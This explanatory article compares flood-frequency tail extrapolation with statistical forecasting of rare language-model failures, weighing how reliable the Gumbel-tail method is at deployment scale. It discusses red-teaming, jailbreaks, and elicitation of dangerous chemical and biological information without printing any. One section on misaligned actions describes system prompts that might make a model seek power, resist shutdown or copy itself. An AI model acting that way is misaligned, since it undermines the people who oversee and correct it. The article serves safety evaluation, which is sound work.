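# When forecasts of rare AI behaviors from evaluation data break down at deployment scale

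## What do flood estimates and forecasts of rare AI failures have in common?

Tail extrapolation is a way of estimating events rarer than any in the data. An analyst fits a curve to the tail of a distribution, meaning its most extreme observations, such as the largest recorded floods on a river, and extends the curve beyond them. Hydrologists use the technique to decide how high to build dams and levees, and the US government has published guidelines for estimating flood frequency since 1967. More recently, AI researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to forecast their rarest failures before release.

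### The gap in scale

Before releasing a model, developers test it on an evaluation set, a collection of queries chosen to bring out unwanted behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, write that a typical set has hundreds to thousands of queries. A deployed model handles billions of queries a day.

An evaluation can easily miss a serious failure that then appears in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation set of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion prompts contains about 100.

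An evaluation that finds no dangerous prompts also doesn't rule out many of them in deployment. If a million randomly drawn prompts include no dangerous one, then at 95% confidence the true rate is below about three in a million. At that upper limit, ten billion queries would include about 30,000 dangerous prompts.

Safety training makes the gap matter more. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that freshly trained models often produce many undesirable outputs. Developers then use further training and guardrails to make those outputs improbable, which moves them into the tail without necessarily eliminating them. As this training becomes more effective, ordinary tests can reveal less about the undesirable outputs that remain.

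Hydrologists have the same trouble with fewer data points. A river gauge may supply 50 annual peaks, one for each year's highest flow, while the dam upstream has to survive a 1,000-year flood. The chance that a 50-year record contains even one flood that large is about 5%. A single flood can also be far larger than any other in a gauge's record. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the current US federal guidelines, reports that a June 1965 flood on Plum Creek in Colorado reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, while the second-largest peak in the gauge's record was 4,430. Without 1965, that record would have given little reason to expect a flood about 35 times as large as any other in it.

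### Return periods and exceedance

The exceedance probability of a flood is the chance that a river reaches or passes a given level in any one year. Its reciprocal is the return period, which is the average time between floods of at least that size if conditions do not change. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and a 1,000-year flood has a 0.1% chance.

Names like "100-year flood" mislead people because they suggest a schedule. The US Geological Survey (USGS) points out in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that 1,000 years of data should include about ten 100-year floods, but one gap between them might be 15 years and another 150. On the Embarras River in Illinois, floods above the 10-year level have come 4 to 28 years apart. USGS now encourages people to speak of a "1-percent annual exceedance probability" flood, a term that is clumsier but harder to misread.

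Small annual risks add up. If each year is independent and has exceedance probability p, the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of no flood in n years. For a 100-year flood over a 30-year mortgage, it is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, which leaves a 26% chance that the house floods at least once. That chance rises to 40% over 50 years and is still only 63% over 100 years, the full return period.

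The flood calculation also applies to AI deployments, with queries in place of years. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same formula for the probability that the riskiest of n deployment queries passes some threshold. For Schwarzer and Niekum's one-in-100-million prompt, a deployment of 100 million queries has a 63% chance of including at least one, the same as the chance of a 100-year flood in a century. At ten billion queries, the chance of including none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero.

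When failures are common enough to count directly, it is enough to multiply the number of queries by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this as a first approximation, with the caveat that it assumes independent queries under fixed conditions and does not model adaptive or adversarial behavior. The exceedance formula requires the same assumptions, as well as a value for p, which neither the hydrologist nor the AI developer has observed.

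### What extreme value theory offers

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that justifies estimating p from less extreme data. Its central result describes the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, that shape must belong to a single family with three types. The result is useful because the analyst does not need to know the original distribution. The central limit theorem plays a similar role for averages.

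The three types differ in how quickly probability runs out at the extreme end:

- A **bounded** tail has a ceiling that no observation can pass.
- A **Gumbel** tail, also called light, has no ceiling here, but each further step of fixed size divides the probability by roughly the same factor.
- A **heavy** tail declines more slowly, so that each doubling of the level divides the probability by roughly the same factor, and enormous values stay possible.

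Cooley, Nychka and Naveau (2005), in *Bayesian Spatial Modeling of Extreme Precipitation Return Levels*, write the equivalent result for all observations above a high threshold u. The chance that such an observation exceeds u by more than z is

(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the type. The distribution is bounded when ξ is negative, Gumbel when it is zero, and heavy-tailed when it is positive. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−z/σ). The next table shows how far above the threshold the rarer observations lie, in units of σ, for three nearby values of ξ.

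| Share of above-threshold observations that go higher | Bounded (ξ = −0.2) | Gumbel (ξ = 0) | Heavy (ξ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.7 | 13.8 | 74.2 |

With a few dozen observations, an analyst mostly sees the first row, where the three curves are close enough for noise to hide the difference. But the forecast depends on the lower rows, and by the last row the heavy tail is about 16 times as high as the bounded one.

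Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their tail has an upper limit. Jones and colleagues therefore transform the probabilities to an unbounded scale and assume a Gumbel tail there.

The theory's guarantee holds only in the limit, and real data sets are finite. Raising the threshold brings the observations closer to the limiting shape but leaves fewer of them to fit. Cooley and colleagues faced this tradeoff with daily rainfall from 56 Colorado weather stations. Their diagnostics suggested that a threshold of 0.64 cm might be adequate for most stations, but they chose 1.1 cm to reduce bias. That left 2.7% of the data, which was enough because they pooled all the stations.

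Some distributions approach the limit more slowly than others, so a forecast can be wrong even when the analyst has the right type. For example, normal (bell-shaped) distributions belong to the Gumbel type, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the tails of these distributions are not the straight lines that the AI forecast assumes, and that the resulting error may not be small for evaluation sets of the size they used.

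### Stationarity, regime change and mixed populations

The theorem also assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. Hydrologists call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the probabilities of the process that produces floods don't change over time. USGS's *Flood-frequency analysis in the Midwest* (2023) describes it as a constant mean, variance and skew (lopsidedness), with past peaks being representative of future ones.

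England and colleagues stress that stationarity is a property of the underlying process, not of the data, and that a stationary process can produce trends lasting decades or even centuries. This makes the assumption of stationarity hard to check, because a run of large floods may reflect a change in the river or just chance. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that, because of climate change, stationarity should no longer be the default assumption in water planning, but the federal guidelines published ten years later still start from it.

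A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, after which older data may describe a different system. A new reservoir holds back water that used to arrive all at once, and paving a valley sends rain into the river faster. Some changes happen on a known date, while others, such as the building of dozens of small reservoirs over many years, may be too gradual to notice from one year to the next but have a large total effect. England and colleagues advise using only records from relatively constant conditions, since a longer record doesn't help if half of it was collected under different conditions. A language model can undergo a regime change when its developer retrains it or adds a filter.

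A different problem arises with a mixed population, where the data come from several causes, each with its own tail. In California's Sierra Nevada, winter rain causes some floods and spring snowmelt causes others, and hydrologists have studied the two separately. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, separating hurricane floods from the rest has improved estimates in some cases. England and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to each cause and then combining the curves, when the causes are distinct and there is enough data. A chatbot's traffic is similarly mixed, since most people ask ordinary questions and a few write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

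Regime changes and mixed populations break a forecast in different ways. After a regime change, there is no longer a single distribution for the theorem to describe. A mixed population can be stationary, with the same causes in the same proportions every year, and the theorem may still apply to it. But if the most dangerous cause is rare, the record is too short for the theorem's limit to be a good approximation. The curve then fits the common cause well, and the fit doesn't reveal the rare one.

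### How far the correspondence goes

To put an AI forecast in the same form, Jones and colleagues assign each query an elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behavior. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment.

| Flood estimation | Forecasting rare AI failures |
|---|---|
| Year | Query |
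| Highest flow of the year | Elicitation probability of the query |
| Flow record | Evaluation set |
| Catchment (the land that drains into the river) | The model together with its users |
| Working life of the dam | Number of queries in deployment |
| Design flood (the flood a structure must withstand) | Worst-query risk |

The comparison in the last row is loose, because engineers choose a design flood with a margin and the AI forecast has none. A dam built for the 1,000-year flood has about a 10% chance of facing a larger flood in a century. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk of n queries as the level that one query in n exceeds. By the exceedance formula, even a perfect estimate of that level has a 63% chance of falling below the true maximum, about the same as the chance that a dam built for the 100-year flood will face a larger one in 100 years. To get the engineers'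 margin, a developer expecting ten billion queries would have to forecast for 100 billion.

AI forecasts can also extrapolate much further than flood estimates. Estimating a 1,000-year flood from 50 years of flow records is a twentyfold extrapolation, and England and colleagues already ask for evidence beyond the gauge record for floods rarer than about one in 200 years. Going from a million queries to ten billion is a 10,000-fold extrapolation, but Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most a factor of 1,000.

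AI developers can send the same query to a model thousands of times and count the failures, while flood forecasters can't rerun the flood of 1965. This partly makes up for having less information in each observation. A river gauge records a graded number every year, including near misses, but a single model response only passes or fails. Rerunning a query recovers the near misses by showing how often it fails, but this can take many runs. If a query fails once in 10,000 responses, 100 reruns will show no failure 99% of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call such direct sampling "highly inefficient" and propose concentrating on partly written responses that seem to be heading for failure. Rerunning also reveals nothing about the kinds of query missing from the evaluation set.

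Users are harder to forecast than weather because people who want a model to misbehave study it, and when one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, ten billion queries contain about 100 dangerous prompts. If somebody posts one of these online and 10,000 people paste it in, the count rises about a hundredfold with no change to the model. The queries are then no longer independent, and the old rate doesn't apply. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that users may take models into new settings, but they studied neither and assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

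A gauge can measure one river for 50 years, but developers replace AI models within months, and each new model may have a different pattern of failures. However, developers can rebuild their record more easily. They can run the old evaluation set on the new model, while a hydrologist whose river has changed must adjust the old record or wait for new floods.

Finally, developers can change the system that produces the tail. They can retrain a model on its worst queries or block whole categories of request. Schwarzer and Niekum train small models so that their tails become easier to extrapolate. River engineers change tails too, by building reservoirs, but England and colleagues exclude rivers whose flow is appreciably regulated from their standard procedure, because the past peaks no longer represent the present river. Similarly, when a developer patches a model in response to an alarming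 forecast, the scores behind that forecast describe only the unpatched model.

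## How is a rare AI behavior forecast from an evaluation set?

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. The developer first estimates each evaluation query's elicitation probability and converts these probabilities to scores. The developer then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the log of their estimated rarity, and extends the line to deployment scale. The fitting takes a few lines of code, and nearly all of the computation goes into estimating the probabilities.

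### Estimating elicitation probabilities

The obvious way to estimate a query's elicitation probability is to run it many times and count the failures, since a single run can miss many of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording can also change the probability, so an estimate applies only to the exact wording tested and can't stand in for a whole topic. One request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an elicitation probability of about one in a million, while the worst of 25 paraphrases had a probability of 0.19.

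Counting occurrences of a rare behavior is slow, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a specific output instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of each token in a fixed sentence gives the exact probability that the model will write that sentence. For each dangerous substance in their tests, they wrote one target sentence containing the harmful information and computed its probability after each query. This takes a single pass through the model and works even when the probability is far too small to find by sampling. However, it doesn't count responses that give the same instructions in different words.

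The paper also uses the probability of one important keyword in the target sentence, given the words before it. This probability is much higher than that of the whole sentence, but it corresponds to a case where an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

### Fitting the line

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001. The probability rises a hundredfold when the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continued, the probability would reach 1 at one query in 100,000 and 100 at one in a million, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

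The elicitation score avoids this problem by stretching the scale near 1:

ψ = −log(−log p)

ψ is the Greek letter psi, and the logarithms are natural. As p approaches 1, −log p shrinks toward zero, so the score grows without limit. A probability of 0.000001 has a score of −2.63, 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and 0.99 has a score of 4.6.

The developer then estimates how rare each score is by sorting the m scores from highest to lowest and assigning the i-th highest an exceedance probability of i/(m + 1), a rule that hydrologists also use to rank floods. In an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the highest score gets a rarity of about one in 1,000 and the tenth highest about one in 100. The ten points in the fit therefore cover a tenfold range of rarity, whatever the size of the set.

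Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives the constants a and b in

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. For a deployment of n queries, the developer sets S to 1/n and solves for the score:

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed, but the line before it in their derivation is correct.) Undoing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability:

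Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

Combining the last two formulas gives −log Q_p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a), which is a power law in n. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q_p(n) by 10^(1/a).

In the example, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 at one query in 100 to 9.2 at one in 1,000. The line through those two points has a = −5.7 and b = −19.5, and extending it reduces −log p by another third for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

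| Number of queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query would fail about once in 10,000 responses, and most tests would record no failure. A straight-line extrapolation to ten billion queries predicts that the riskiest one would fail more often than not. This forecast is a single number with no error range, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

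### Why the tail might be straight

On a Gumbel tail, each equal increase in score divides the exceedance probability by about the same factor, so the log of that probability falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues use an analogy with the scaling laws of model training to suggest why elicitation scores might have such a tail. In those laws, the log of a model's average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the log of training compute. They suggest that taking the worst of n queries is a little like running n steps of optimization, so the same pattern might appear. They present this as intuition rather than proof, and list checking the fit of the other extreme value types as future work.

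In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) suggest that the scaling law may reflect how much the prompts in a data set differ in harmfulness, more than how much a model's outputs vary in any one situation. If so, a straight tail on one set of prompts is weak evidence of a straight tail on another, even for the same model.

### Three measures of deployment risk

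Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The simplest is the worst-query risk of n queries, whose forecast is just Q_p(n).

Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. To forecast it, the developer finds the number of queries n′ at which Q_p(n′) equals τ and takes 1/n′. In the example, the line reaches 0.1 at about 2.6 million queries and 0.5 at about 2.4 billion. A deployment of ten billion queries would therefore contain about four that produce the behavior at least half the time. This measure is useful when the developer is concerned about prompts that reliably produce the behavior, because anyone who finds one can reuse it.

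Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking ordinary ones from the evaluation set and any rarer than one in m from the fitted line. This measure is the relevant one when a single failure would be catastrophic.

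Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. The line in the example implies about 1.3 bad responses per million queries, and so about a 74% chance of at least one, although the riskiest query has a forecast elicitation probability of only 0.065. About two-thirds of the expected bad responses come from roughly 1,000 queries with elicitation probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.017. Blocking the ten riskiest queries would leave most of the risk in place.

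### Tests on dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the keyword, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then scored the rest on four Anthropic models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each (the model before its training as an assistant).

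Nobody knows the true worst-query risk of a billion queries, so the researchers tested their forecasts on smaller simulated deployments. They divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores and computed the expected maximum of n draws from it. They call this the log-normal method because it treats −log p as log-normal.

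The main measure of accuracy is the average log error, the difference between the base-10 logs of the forecast and of the true value. It was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal, so their forecasts were typically off by factors of 47 and 235. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because a model rarely writes one exact sentence.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their typical miss was a factor of 47, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. At that size, 100,000 queries allow only one split for each question and model, so the 86% describes at most 76 forecasts.

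Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's log error from 2.0 to 1.3, but the log-normal method's only from 2.4 to 2.3. Jones and colleagues conjecture that the ten highest scores are more likely to lie in the true tail when the set is larger. With 100 queries, those ten are the top tenth of the data, which is not very extreme.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased and conclude that both methods are biased. But even a perfect forecast of this kind would be too low about 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail method's upward bias is larger than it appears when compared with 50%. Overestimating the risk is better than underestimating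 it, but nobody chose the size of this bias, and a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin.

The forecasts showed a similar bias when used to plan red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extended. The task was to predict whether a fixed budget would find a more dangerous query if spent on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

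To forecast behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues switched to keyword probabilities, because almost no query makes an exact sentence likely. They made forecasts for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, concentrating on behavior too rare to appear in the evaluation set. The Gumbel-tail method had a log error of about 0.8, meaning its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six, while the log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of several thousand. The log-normal method got worse with more data, as its log error rose from 3.3 with 100 queries to 4.0 with 1,000. A curve fitted to the bulk of the scores can be only slightly too low in the tail and still give a estimate that is far off for how often scores cross a high threshold.

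Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved their log error, to about 0.4, but a developer with only one evaluation set has only one forecast to use.

The researchers used 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with log errors of 1.3 and 2.5. They simulated the larger deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, which added more attempts but no new kinds of query. They acknowledge that this slightly understates the true risk.

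| Forecast | Gumbel-tail log error (typical miss) | Log-normal log error (typical miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 (47×) | 2.4 (235×) |
| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | 0.8 (6×) | 3.7 (4,500×) |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 (19×) | 2.5 (330×) |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1×) | 0.12 (1.3×) |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.0 (11×) | 4.1 (12,500×) |

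### Tests closer to real harm

Developers care whether a model gives useful instructions in any wording, so target sentences are a weak proxy. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test by repeated sampling. They collected at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted a response as harmful if it contained the keyword. This measure doesn't depend on exact phrasing, but it is still crude because a response can contain the keyword without being very useful.

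The forecasts were more accurate than assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the riskiest evaluation query. Their average absolute log error for worst-query risk was 0.17 (the appendix gives 0.12), compared with 0.47 for that assumption. They also correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases that matter most, where some deployment query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no evaluation query did. However, the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries, so the longest extrapolation was a factor of 100.

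*Estimating Tail Risks* measured harm directly using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain counting. It samples from an altered, less safe copy of the model, which produces harmful responses more often, then reweights those responses to recover the original model's probabilities. The paper also predicts worst-query risk on unseen queries, but this is weak evidence for extrapolating to much larger deployments, because its deployment set was only a little over twice the size of its evaluation set. It also used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, and its random split could put paraphrases of the same 309 requests in both sets.

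### Tests on misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the method works when users mean no harm. Companies that build products on a model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about its role and manner. Some system prompts might make a model more inclined to seek power, resist being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. In these tests, each system prompt counts as a query.

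Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. It also wrote 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. In one question, a government agency wants help with decisions. The model can analyze the agency's existing policies or create new ones, and creating new ones counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

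The Gumbel-tail method's average absolute error for worst-query risk was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal. Jones and colleagues highlight this result in Anthropic's summary, but the comparison includes many easy cases in which the evaluation set already contained a system prompt that made the misaligned option more likely. When no evaluation prompt did so, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a narrower gap. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the Gumbel-tail method had almost no advantage. Its absolute error was slightly larger (0.07 against 0.06) and its log error slightly smaller (0.10 against 0.14).

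The Gumbel-tail method again forecast behavior frequency far more accurately, with a log error of 1.0 against 4.1. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions are synthetic and few, and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

### Conditions outside the original tests

In each misuse test, the same generator produced the evaluation and deployment queries from the same instructions, which guaranteed that the two sets matched. Developers have no such guarantee, though Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small beta test can supply representative queries.

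Jones and colleagues' longest extrapolation of worst-query risk was from 100 queries to 90,000. They argue that reaching billions requires only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot, but going from 1,000 queries to ten billion extends the line by seven factors of ten, and their tests from 1,000 queries extended it by less than two. They had a good practical reason to stop there, since checking a forecast for a billion queries means scoring a billion queries. Forecasts beyond their range therefore assume that the tail stays straight.

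All the models they tested date from 2024. Schwarzer and Niekum later applied the same forecast to eleven newer open models, six from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3, without further training. They used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. For each model, they repeated the forecast on 200 random draws and took the median error.

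The forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with each model's largest underestimate, the true worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The smallest and largest of these errors came from the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. Neither family's errors showed a steady trend with model size.

These forecasts were mostly too low, whereas those of Jones and colleagues were usually too high. The newer results are for each model's worst deployment size, so they look worse than a typical case. The evaluation sets were also smaller, and their prompts came from many real users instead of one generator, so a set of 44 prompts could easily lack the most dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that one behavior and one collection of prompts can't establish a general law. Their largest model has 32 billion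 parameters, so the method's accuracy on frontier models is still unknown.

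## How far can a short record be extended?

A tail forecast can be badly wrong even if the river or the model never changes and the data contain every kind of event in the right proportions. The few extreme observations used in the fit may be high or low by chance, and the real tail may not have the shape the analyst assumed. Both errors grow as the forecast extends further beyond the data. A rainfall record from the coast of Venezuela illustrates how much the assumed shape can matter.

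### The Venezuelan rain of December 1999

On December 15, 1999, just over 410 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport, near Caracas. The previous wettest day in the airport's record, which began in 1951, had little more than a third as much. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, give an estimated death toll of 30,000. They write that simple extreme value analyses had given no particular cause for concern before the disaster.

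*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) compares the return periods that several methods give when applied to the data from before the disaster. The last column converts each return period into the chance of at least one such day in 50 years.

| Method | Return period of 410 mm in a day | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, annual maxima, best fit | 17,600,000 years | 1 in 350,000 |
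| Gumbel, annual maxima, Bayesian | 2,170,000 years | 1 in 43,000 |
| GEV, annual maxima, best fit | 4,280 years | 1.2% |
| GEV, annual maxima, Bayesian | 660 years | 7% |
| Daily rain, one season, Bayesian | 260 years | 18% |
| Daily rain, two seasons, Bayesian | 130 years | 32% |

The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution includes all three tail types, so an analyst who fits it estimates the shape ξ from the data. The Gumbel analysis sets ξ to zero in advance. That assumption accounts for a factor of about 4,000 in the return period, while all the other changes together account for a factor of about 33.

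A best-fit estimate uses only the curve that fits the data best, while the Bayesian estimates average over all the curves consistent with the data. Some of those curves have heavy tails, which raise the estimated probability of an enormous flood or storm.

The bottom two rows use more of the data. Annual maxima leave out the second-worst storm of a wet year, even if it was worse than anything in the year before. Daily totals were available from 1961, so Coles and Pericchi could use every day above a threshold. They also divided the year into two seasons and estimated when each began. If one season has a heavier tail, it produces most of the extreme rain, and fitting a single curve to the whole year mixes in data from the milder season, which makes the tail look lighter.

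Sisson and colleagues later checked whether the result depended on the choice of two seasons. They estimated the number of seasons from the data and found a probability of 87% for two, 12% for three, and practically zero for one. The return period stayed at about 130 years.

All of these analyses came after the disaster, and a method chosen after an event can usually make it look less surprising. Each step has good reasons behind it that don't depend on the outcome, but nobody knows whether 130 years is closer to the truth than 660. When Sisson and colleagues added the 1999 storm to the data, their estimate fell to 70 years.

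The airport at San Juan, Puerto Rico, is a fairer test because the area had no recent catastrophe. The Gumbel fit to its 35 annual maxima puts the 1,000-year daily rainfall at 312 mm, while the best-fit GEV gives 609 mm and the Bayesian GEV gives 1,404 mm. The estimate of ξ was 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20, so the data couldn't rule out a Gumbel tail. Sisson and colleagues concede that a level as high as their Bayesian estimate might be physically unrealistic and too expensive to build for. The Gumbel estimate looks dangerously low in Venezuela, but that doesn't make the most cautious alternative correct everywhere.

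### Extremes that arrive together

The rain in Venezuela lasted several days. *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (Süveges and Davison, 2012) attributes the failure of the standard models to inaccurate modeling of the tail and inadequate treatment of clusters of rare events. The paper's model describes extreme rain on this coast as a mixture of several types of cluster, in proportions that change with the season.

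Clustering can increase the damage, since a hillside that can absorb one day of heavy rain may collapse on the third. Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003) note in *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* that rain on successive days made the 1999 catastrophe worse. But when they repeated their analysis for rainfall totals over different lengths of time, they reached broadly similar conclusions about how plausible the event had been. The tail's shape therefore seems to have mattered more than the clustering for whether anyone could have foreseen the catastrophe.

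Clusters also reduce the information in a record, because an analyst learns less about the tail from three extreme days in one storm than from three extreme days in different years. They can also leave gaps in the record. Sisson and colleagues mention that one extreme day in Venezuela broke the recording equipment, so the next day's extreme rain was not recorded.

An evaluation set can have the same problem. If six of its ten highest-scoring queries reword the same jailbreak, the fit uses closer to five independent observations than ten, and the points may look misleadingly orderly.

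### Why short records make heavy tails look light

Heavy tails seem to be common in rainfall, so the Gumbel distribution is probably not a reasonable default there. *How extreme is extreme?* (Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos, 2013) compared four theoretical tails with the most extreme observations in 15,029 daily rainfall records from around the world, each covering 50 to 172 years. The heavier tails fit the observations better than the lighter ones that hydrologists used more often.

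A heavy tail is easy to miss in a short record. In *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, Koutsoyiannis generated thousands of artificial records from a distribution with ξ = 0.15, a typical value for extreme rain, and tested each for departure from a Gumbel tail. The test failed to reject the Gumbel in 80% of the 20-year records and 62% of the 50-year records. One common fitting method, which matches the mean, variance and skew of the data, was also strongly biased toward light tails. Its average estimate of ξ was about zero with 20 years of data and about 0.03 with 50 years.

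Confusing ξ = 0 with ξ = 0.15 matters much more than the small difference between them suggests. When ξ = 0.15, one in a million of the observations above a threshold exceeds it by more than 46 scale units, compared with 14 for a Gumbel tail (ξ = 0).

The same thing happens with real data. A 136-year series of the wettest days in Athens has a heavy tail, but the Gumbel distribution seemed adequate for short pieces of it. An analyst who started measuring in 1960 would have had no good reason to doubt the Gumbel.

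Koutsoyiannis also explains how a heavy tail can arise when no single period has one. Suppose that storm sizes in any one period follow an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, but that the rate α at which this tail declines varies between periods according to a gamma distribution. Averaged over all periods, the chance that a storm exceeds y is

(1 + y/β)^(−τ)

The constants β and τ describe how α varies. The tail is heavy because, for large y, each doubling of y divides the probability by about 2^τ. The most extreme storms come disproportionately from the few periods when the tail declines slowly, and a short record may contain none of those periods.

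Convergence to the Gumbel distribution can also be very slow. Koutsoyiannis plotted the exact distribution of the largest of n draws, first from a normal distribution and then from a skewed one that resembles rainfall. Both plots still differed visibly from their Gumbel limit at n = one million, which is far more than the perhaps 10 to 100 storms in a year.

Lake Managua in Nicaragua shows how little the quality of a curve's fit can help in choosing between forecasts. In 1998 Hurricane Mitch sent about 4,000 million cubic meters of water into the lake, more than double the previous maximum. Earlier analysts had found that the Gumbel fitted the lake's record poorly, and had thrown out the smaller observations until it fitted. Sisson and colleagues fitted both curves to the years before Mitch. The return period of the 1998 event was about 820,000 years under the Gumbel and 916 years under the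 GEV. The forecasts differ by a factor of about 900, but by the likelihoods they report, the data were only about nine times as probable under the GEV as under the Gumbel, which is moderate evidence for the GEV.

### Whether better mathematics has helped

In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), the hydrologist Vít Klemeš disputed the claim that increasingly refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more accurate or credible than the empirical methods of 50 years earlier, when engineers plotted the observed flows and extended the curve by eye. He described the modern distributions as "disguised in rigorous mathematical garb" and thought them quite likely less valid for rare events than the old freehand curves. A companion paper, *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. II*, examines the "myths" about upper tails that such theories have generated.

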